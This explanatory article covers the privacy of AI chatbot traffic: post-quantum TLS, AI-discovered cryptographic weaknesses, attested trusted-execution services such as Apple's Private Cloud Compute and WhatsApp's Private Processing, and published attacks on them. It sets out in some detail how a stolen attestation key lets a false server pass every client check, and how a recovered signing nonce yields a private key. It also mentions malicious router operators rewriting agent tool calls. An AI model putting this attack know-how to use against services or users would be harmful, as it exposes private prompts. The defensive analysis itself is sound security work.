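A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. This lets it do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm could break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography on a large enough quantum computer. Errors are frequent in physical qubits, so it takes hundreds of them to form one reliable "logical" qubit.

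Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, collect the latest estimates:

| Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys, earlier estimate | About 20 million | 8 hours |
| RSA with 2,048-bit keys, 2025 estimate | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| 256-bit elliptic curve, March 2026 estimate | Under 500,000 | Minutes |

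Today's quantum computers have between hundreds and a few thousand physical qubits, at least a hundred times too few. But the number needed is falling. The elliptic-curve estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) requires almost 20 times fewer qubits than earlier ones. The team withheld the design but published a mathematical proof that they have it. Their estimate is for the curve that Bitcoin uses, but X25519, a popular choice in TLS, is about the same size and should be about as hard to break.

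Babbush and colleagues also distinguish fast quantum computers from slower ones, which might take too long to steal a cryptocurrency payment before it goes through. An eavesdropper who has recorded encrypted traffic can wait, so a slower machine would be enough to decrypt it.

Forward secrecy still helps here, because the attacker has to break each session separately. If breaking one took ten minutes, a single machine could break about 53,000 sessions a year, which is enough to spy on chosen people but very few compared with the number a popular chatbot handles. With the older RSA method, breaking the server's one key would let the attacker decrypt every session.

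Quantum computers are a much smaller threat to AES, the cipher that encrypts the conversation itself. The best quantum attack known on AES with 128-bit keys takes about 2^64 steps, which must run one after another. At one microsecond per step, the attack would take more than 500,000 years, and 10,000 machines would make it only about 100 times faster.

### The hybrid key exchange

The replacement for Diffie–Hellman in TLS is ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2024. Its security depends on the difficulty of solving large systems of equations that contain small random errors. The client creates a fresh key pair and sends the public key to the server, which uses it to encrypt a random secret that only the client can recover.

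Clients and servers usually run ML-KEM alongside an elliptic-curve exchange, in a combination called X25519MLKEM768. They derive the session keys from both secrets, so an attacker has to break both methods. This protects users if ML-KEM, which is much newer, turns out to have a flaw. The client's half of the exchange grows from 32 bytes to 1,216 and the server's from 32 to 1,120, but both are still smaller than many prompts.

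Both sides of a connection must support post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, reports that 73% of human connections to its network use it, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). The figure in Cloudflare's 2025 review was 52%, according to heise online's *Cloudflare Report*. Support is less common among websites in general. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) cites a count in which 41% of the top million sites supported it in February 2026, up from 28% eleven months earlier.

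The 73% figure is a poor guide to AI traffic because it leaves out bots, and an agent calling a model's API is more like a bot than a person using a browser. Agents rely on software libraries, and an old library will use the classical key exchange even if the server offers the post-quantum one. The figure also covers only the connection to Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* separately tracks support on its customers' own servers.

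Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and their most critical systems sooner. Anthropic (2026) published the plan in a joint statement on 5 December. It isn't clear from the statement whether the companies' APIs already accept the hybrid exchange. A provider that puts its service behind Cloudflare automatically gets the hybrid exchange on the link between the user and Cloudflare.

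Certificates are further behind. The connections that Cloudflare counts as protected still use classical signatures to prove the server's identity. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue a new kind of certificate by the end of March 2027. It has also moved its deadline for completing the whole switch from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026).

### Do the AI-found results weaken TLS?

None of the attacks that AI companies published in 2026 breaks a cipher or key exchange used in TLS. But Anthropic and OpenAI have found other weaknesses that they are keeping secret, and these probably affect mathematics that TLS relies on.

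The first published results came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described how its model Claude Mythos Preview found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES. The HAWK attack roughly halved the scheme's effective key size, and its designers withdrew it. TLS never used HAWK. The AES attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but it works only on a version with seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling.

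Even against the weakened AES, the attack is far from practical. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that the attacker must get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under one key. At a billion messages per second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. The article also argues that ciphers like AES are likely to resist AI well because their designers deliberately made them messy. Public-key methods need a neat mathematical structure, and few people have studied the available structures closely, so AI has more chance of finding something new in them.

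In a result from 30 November, an unreleased Claude model found a faster quantum method for problems related to those behind ML-KEM. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, explains that the speed-up applies as one dimension of the problem grows, and ML-KEM keeps that dimension fixed at 256. A review group of 21 cryptographers agreed with Anthropic that ML-KEM isn't broken. An MIT cryptographer said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026).

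The unpublished weaknesses are more serious. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. They did not name any algorithms and are withholding their methods.

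Their statement recommends switching to the post-quantum standards, which it says don't share the weaknesses. Those standards replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves but not AES, so the weaknesses probably affect at least one of the three they replace. TLS without the hybrid exchange depends on those three for both key agreement and certificates.

Valsorda (2026) goes further in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferring that 256-bit elliptic curves, including X25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", partly because the NSA's guidance still permits a larger curve and RSA for some purposes. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since a quantum attack wouldn't be urgent without a breakthrough in quantum computers. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same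 larger curve and RSA, so the agency would probably have listed them even without a new attack.

Hurst is right that the NSA's wording doesn't settle whether elliptic curves have a real weakness, but there is other evidence. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who was briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' keys on P-256, a 256-bit curve, on 15 March 2027, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where*. That is short notice for such a widely used curve. Both could be precautions, but they make a real weakness seem more likely than the NSA's wording alone does.

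If Valsorda is right, an eavesdropper with recordings of ordinary X25519 sessions may be able to decrypt them without a quantum computer, by obtaining or rediscovering the secret method. ML-KEM would still protect sessions that used X25519MLKEM768.

### How urgent the switch is

Sceptics can point to American and British officials, who both said that the discoveries posed no immediate threat, though the NSA also called them a significant threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the American statements. Both can be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, and the NSA was including future quantum computers in its assessment.

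The older reason for scepticism is that nobody has built a quantum computer anywhere near the necessary size. Żarski and colleagues write that scaling up the newest methods of error correction remains challenging. An eavesdropper also has to pay to store recordings for years without knowing which ones matter. Attackers are already stealing prompts and API keys from routers and providers, so a company with a limited security budget may prevent more harm by dealing with those thefts first.

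This is a good argument against panic and against rushing to replace equipment that is hard to update, but a weak one against the hybrid key exchange, which Żarski and colleagues say organisations can adopt now at little cost. The hardware argument also doesn't apply to an attack that runs on ordinary computers. The companies haven't revealed what their attack would cost or what machine it needs, and they acknowledge that other laboratories could make similar discoveries.

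Even after an attack becomes practical, a provider can stop new forgeries by replacing its certificates. But adding ML-KEM at that point won't protect conversations that someone has already recorded.

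## Encryption that ends inside attested hardware

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage use end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. In a chatbot conversation, the recipient is the company's server, which must decrypt the prompt so the model can answer it. Encrypting a prompt "end to end" to an ordinary server would therefore add little to what TLS already provides.

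Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how users' data could leak if an engineer fixing an outage accidentally copied it, or if a machine that decrypts incoming traffic logged thousands of requests. The company running the service can promise to prevent this, but outsiders can't check. Several AI services therefore decrypt prompts only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), the part of a processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. Users then have to trust the hardware and the software inside the TEE, but not everyone with access to the server.

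### How a phone checks a distant server

Before it sends a prompt, the user's device needs evidence that the TEE is genuine. Attestation provides this: the processor signs a report that includes a measurement, which is a hash of the software in the TEE. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), last updated in October 2026, describes the steps for the service that summarises WhatsApp messages and suggests replies:

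1. The phone sends the server a nonce.
2. The TEE creates a new key pair and keeps the private key to itself.
3. The processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the nonce and a hash of the public key. AMD, which makes the processor, vouches for the signing key with a certificate.
4. The phone checks the signature using AMD's root key, which is built into WhatsApp. It also checks that the nonce and public key match, and that a public log lists the measurement.
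5. If every check succeeds, the phone sets up an encrypted connection to the TEE and sends the request.

In symbols, the processor signs

report = Sign(*m*, *n*, *H*(*k*))

where *m* is the measurement, *n* the nonce and *k* the TEE's public key. The nonce prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The hash of the key prevents a man-in-the-middle from attaching their own key to someone else's genuine report.

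Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. A program that sent every prompt to its developer would also get a valid report. The public log helps because it lets researchers find out which software the phones accept and inspect that software.

The method can also fail when the software is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a legitimate server but encrypted its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected WhatsApp's Private Processing. Part of the problem is that the attestation report describes the software but not the machine's location. Meta now logs the identities of its authorised machines,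 which could help phones reject machines that aren't Meta's.

### Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Confer

| Service | What outsiders can check | Who hides the user's address | What users must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software, which Apple publishes and lists in a public log | A relay that another company runs | Apple's hardware and keys, or those of Intel, NVIDIA and Google for servers in Google's cloud |
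| Google's Private AI Compute | Hashes of the software | Relays that other companies run | Google's hardware, software and key service |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Most of the software, which Meta offers to eligible researchers, and a log that Cloudflare keeps | Fastly, though some features later reveal the address to Meta | AMD, NVIDIA, Meta's physical security, and models that Meta keeps private |
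| Confer | Source code that others can rebuild and compare with the attested software | Apparently nobody | The chip makers and whoever has physical access to the servers |

Apple's service goes furthest in limiting what a single break-in can reveal. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only a small group of servers can read it, and a relay hides the sender's IP address. An attacker who controls one server therefore can't easily steer a chosen person's requests to it. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its staff have no ordinary way to read a prompt.

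The security company Trail of Bits objected in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits how much users can rely on them. Apple could in principle certify a false server. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) partly answers this objection for the servers Apple has since added in Google's cloud. Attestation of components there that could leak data depends on two independent companies, so stealing or misusing one company's key shouldn't be enough to fake it. Apple also keeps a ledger of the hardware, similar to a public ledger, that nobody can edit unnoticed. But Apple said in June that it was still phasing in some protections over the summer.

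Google's service is harder for outsiders to check. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes hashes of its software. A hash can confirm that two files are identical, but it doesn't show what a program does. Google's own systems also check each server's attestation against internal values and give a secret key to those that pass, which phones accept as proof. Google planned to let outside experts inspect this process later. It also commissioned an audit from NCC Group (2025), which spent 100 person-days on the project but did not examine the AMD platform or the phone apps. The audit is therefore weak evidence that the hardware can protect the secrets it holds.

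Meta lets researchers inspect the code for WhatsApp's service, but not the models or the standing instructions it gives them. This matters because a model can start a web search, and Meta then receives the query in plaintext and passes it to a search company. The service allows up to five searches per prompt, each of up to 100 characters, and the total of 500 characters is enough to reveal an illness and its symptoms. Users can see the queries and switch web search off.

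Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit of the service, found 28 issues, eight of them serious. One was that attestation didn't guarantee that a report was fresh, so an attacker might have been able to reuse an old one. The nonce in the current design addresses this. WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's AI, now runs on the same system, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*.

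Confer, a chatbot from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, also checks attestation before sending a prompt, and it encrypts saved chats with keys that stay on the user's devices. It doesn't seem to use a third-party relay, so users who want to hide their IP address from Confer need a VPN or something similar.

### A router inside an enclave

These services protect only the models their operators choose to offer. AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, protects requests that pass through a router to ordinary providers. It puts the part of the router that decrypts messages inside an enclave, another name for a TEE. The router's operator still handles accounts and billing outside the enclave.

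With AEGIS, a small program on the developer's computer checks the enclave's attestation and sends nothing until the check succeeds. The enclave then forwards the request to the provider and returns the reply without changing either. The list of permitted providers is part of the measured software, so the operator can't redirect a prompt to their own server. In the researchers' tests, a malicious operator could rewrite tool calls and copy passwords on an ordinary router, but not with AEGIS.

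Someone still has to check that the software in the enclave is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the core of their software to 851 lines of code to make this easier. They planted ten flaws in it and asked two coding agents to look for them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The test was small and the researchers designed the flaws themselves, so it doesn't show that an agent would find a carefully hidden one.

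AEGIS adds little delay:

| Request | Median added delay |
|---|---|
| Small request | 5.7 ms |
| 1 MB request | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request | 183 ms |
| Opening a session (once) | 12 ms |

Without an enclave, the same relay added 3.7 milliseconds to a small request, so the enclave added only 2.0 more. Replies from real providers took about a second. A coding agent's request with a 200,000-token conversation is only about 1 MB, at five bytes per token.

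The operator can still see each customer's account, provider and token usage, as well as the sizes and timing of messages. It is well placed to try packet-size attacks on encrypted replies because every customer's traffic passes through its machine. AEGIS also doesn't preserve any padding the provider adds to its network traffic. Xie and colleagues suggest adding padding inside the enclave, where the operator couldn't turn it off, but they haven't built this.

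The provider still reads the whole prompt. Customers must also trust Amazon, because the prototype runs on its cloud hardware. One advantage is that a router operator who rents a machine from Amazon can't open it and attach equipment to its memory.

### TEE.fail

A TEE encrypts the data it writes to memory, so someone who taps the wires to the memory chips should see only ciphertext. In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that uses this ciphertext to steal attestation keys. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built an interposer, a circuit board that records traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The equipment cost under $1,000 second-hand, while earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a setup.

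The attackers needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Their interposer could record only one of the server's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel.

The attack exploits the fact that the memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. To sign a report, an Intel processor picks a secret random number and uses it to look up values in a small table. Chuang and colleagues learned what each encrypted value looked like, watched which ones the processor read, and so worked out the random number. With this type of signature, that is enough to calculate the private key:

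*d* = (*s* × *r*ₙ − *h*) / *r* mod *q*

Here *d* is the private key, *r*ₙ is the secret random number, *h* is the hash of the signed message, and *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature. The modulus *q* is public. An attacker who knows the random number used for one signature can therefore compute the private key from that signature alone.

The researchers extracted Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies a machine's other attestation keys, from a fully updated server. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program running inside a TEE, but not the processor's own attestation key.

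A stolen attestation key works on any machine because the client checks only a signature, not the hardware itself. An attacker can run an ordinary, unprotected server, copy the expected measurement from the public log, and use the stolen key to sign a report containing that measurement, the client's nonce, and the attacker's own public key. The report passes every check, so the client encrypts the prompt with the attacker's key. The attacker still has to get the client to connect to the false server, which is easy for the service's operator but harder for an outsider.

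Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this with Phala's software for running programs in TEEs. They ran a language model's chat interface without any protection, and it still passed NVIDIA's attestation because they presented a report from a GPU in a different computer. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum.

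### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no fix because its trusted execution environment isn't meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel takes the same position, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

This is a reasonable answer for a company that rents a server from a large cloud provider and trusts it to keep the building secure. It is much less reassuring for people who use a TEE because they don't trust the operator, who has physical access to the servers. WhatsApp promises that even Meta can't read users' messages in its service, and Meta quotes a definition in which a TEE hides data even from people with physical access, but AMD does not promise that level of protection. Meta adds data-centre security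 and the relay as further protection, though it runs the data centres itself.

Apple plans for physical attacks. It takes high-resolution images of the components in its own servers before sealing them, fits switches that detect tampering, and has an outside observer monitor the checks. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple considers TEEs insufficient by themselves. The ledger of hardware in Google's cloud should also stop someone from using a key stolen from an unlisted server.

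Others want attestation to reveal where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can move a protected program to hardware in an uncontrolled place without the client noticing. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a remedy that requires evidence from the data centre as well as the chip maker, and says Intel has announced a similar feature. The remedy would stop a hobbyist with a stolen key and a server at home, but not necessarily a dishonest data-centre employee.

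Chip makers sometimes release fixes for physical attacks. In December 2025, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* announced updates for a physical attack that could let attackers run their own code on the processor's security chip, although AMD considered the attack out of scope.

Physical attacks have also become easier to hide. TEE.fail requires bulky equipment and slows the memory down, which an operator might notice. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small board that works at full speed and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory ignore chosen writes, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. Encryption doesn't expose this, because the old data still decrypts correctly. The attack can interfere with TEEs on Intel and AMD processors, and can forge attestation reports on Intel's.

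### Attacks that need only software

The out-of-scope argument doesn't apply to attacks by software on the server, which TEEs are designed to withstand. Researchers disclosed several such attacks on AMD processors in 2026.

*Mior* (2026) attacks the processor while it sets up its protections. The attacker redirects the security chip's memory traffic to a device they control, so the setup appears to succeed but important protections are never switched on. Software outside the TEE can then read or change the data inside, or forge attestation reports. An earlier attack, Fabricked, also exploited the processor's internal network. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, the machine's start-up firmware is supposed to lock the network's settings, but a malicious version can skip this step. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a TEE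 has left in the processor's cache.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the attack that may be hardest to fix. It extracts the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The processor combines this secret with its firmware's version numbers, so that a machine running old, faulty firmware can't attest that it is up to date. But someone with the secret can probably calculate the key for any version, including one that fixes the flaw. The attack is known to work only on Milan, an older generation.

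These attacks are a more serious problem for private AI services than TEE.fail, because a hacker who takes over the server's software could carry them out remotely. Both WhatsApp's and Google's services rely on AMD's TEE. There is no public evidence that anyone has used these attacks against them. WhatsApp also rejects processors whose firmware is below a minimum version, so Meta can exclude machines that lack a fix. A TEE still makes spying harder, because an attacker has to break the hardware's protection instead of opening a log file.

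### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware with a prompt, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The small RSA key from the earlier example, with public numbers 33 and 3 and private number 7, can illustrate this. A user encrypts 2 as 2^3 mod 33, which is 8, and 4 as 4^3 mod 33, which is 31. The server multiplies the encrypted values, 8 and 31, and gets 17 mod 33. The user decrypts this as 17^7 mod 33, which is 8, the product of 2 and 4.

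RSA only allows multiplication on encrypted data. Fully homomorphic encryption allows addition and multiplication, which is enough to run a language model. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on it, and only the user can decrypt the answer. A stolen attestation key would not help an attacker read the conversation, because the server never has the readable text.

Computing on encrypted data is slow because each encrypted number is much larger than the original, and each operation adds a little random error that the server must regularly remove with a slow extra calculation. Cachemir, a research system from early 2026, took a little under 100 seconds on a GPU to generate one token with Llama-3-8B, a small model. Without encryption, a GPU can run the same model several thousand times faster, generating dozens of tokens per second. At 100 seconds per token, a 100-token answer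 would take almost three hours. Later systems may be faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to be usable in a chatbot.

Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show that the server ran the right model. That would take a separate mathematical proof, like those FlashProve produces.

### Running the model locally

When a model runs on the user's own device, the prompt doesn't have to cross a network, so an eavesdropper has no packets to measure and there is no operator to trust. Apple argues that on-device processing is also easier to verify, because users control their devices and researchers can inspect the hardware and software.

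The main limit on running models on the device is memory. At half a byte per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 4 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop, but one with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB and doesn't fit. Smaller models are good enough for tasks such as summarising messages but generally worse at long or difficult work. Apple therefore runs models on the device where it can and sends more demanding requests to the cloud.

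A conversation with a local model stays private only if the surrounding software also keeps it private. An agent that searches the web or calls a remote tool still sends out part of what the user typed, and malware on the laptop can read the conversation. But when a small model can answer a sensitive question, running that model offline protects the prompt better than any of the cloud services.
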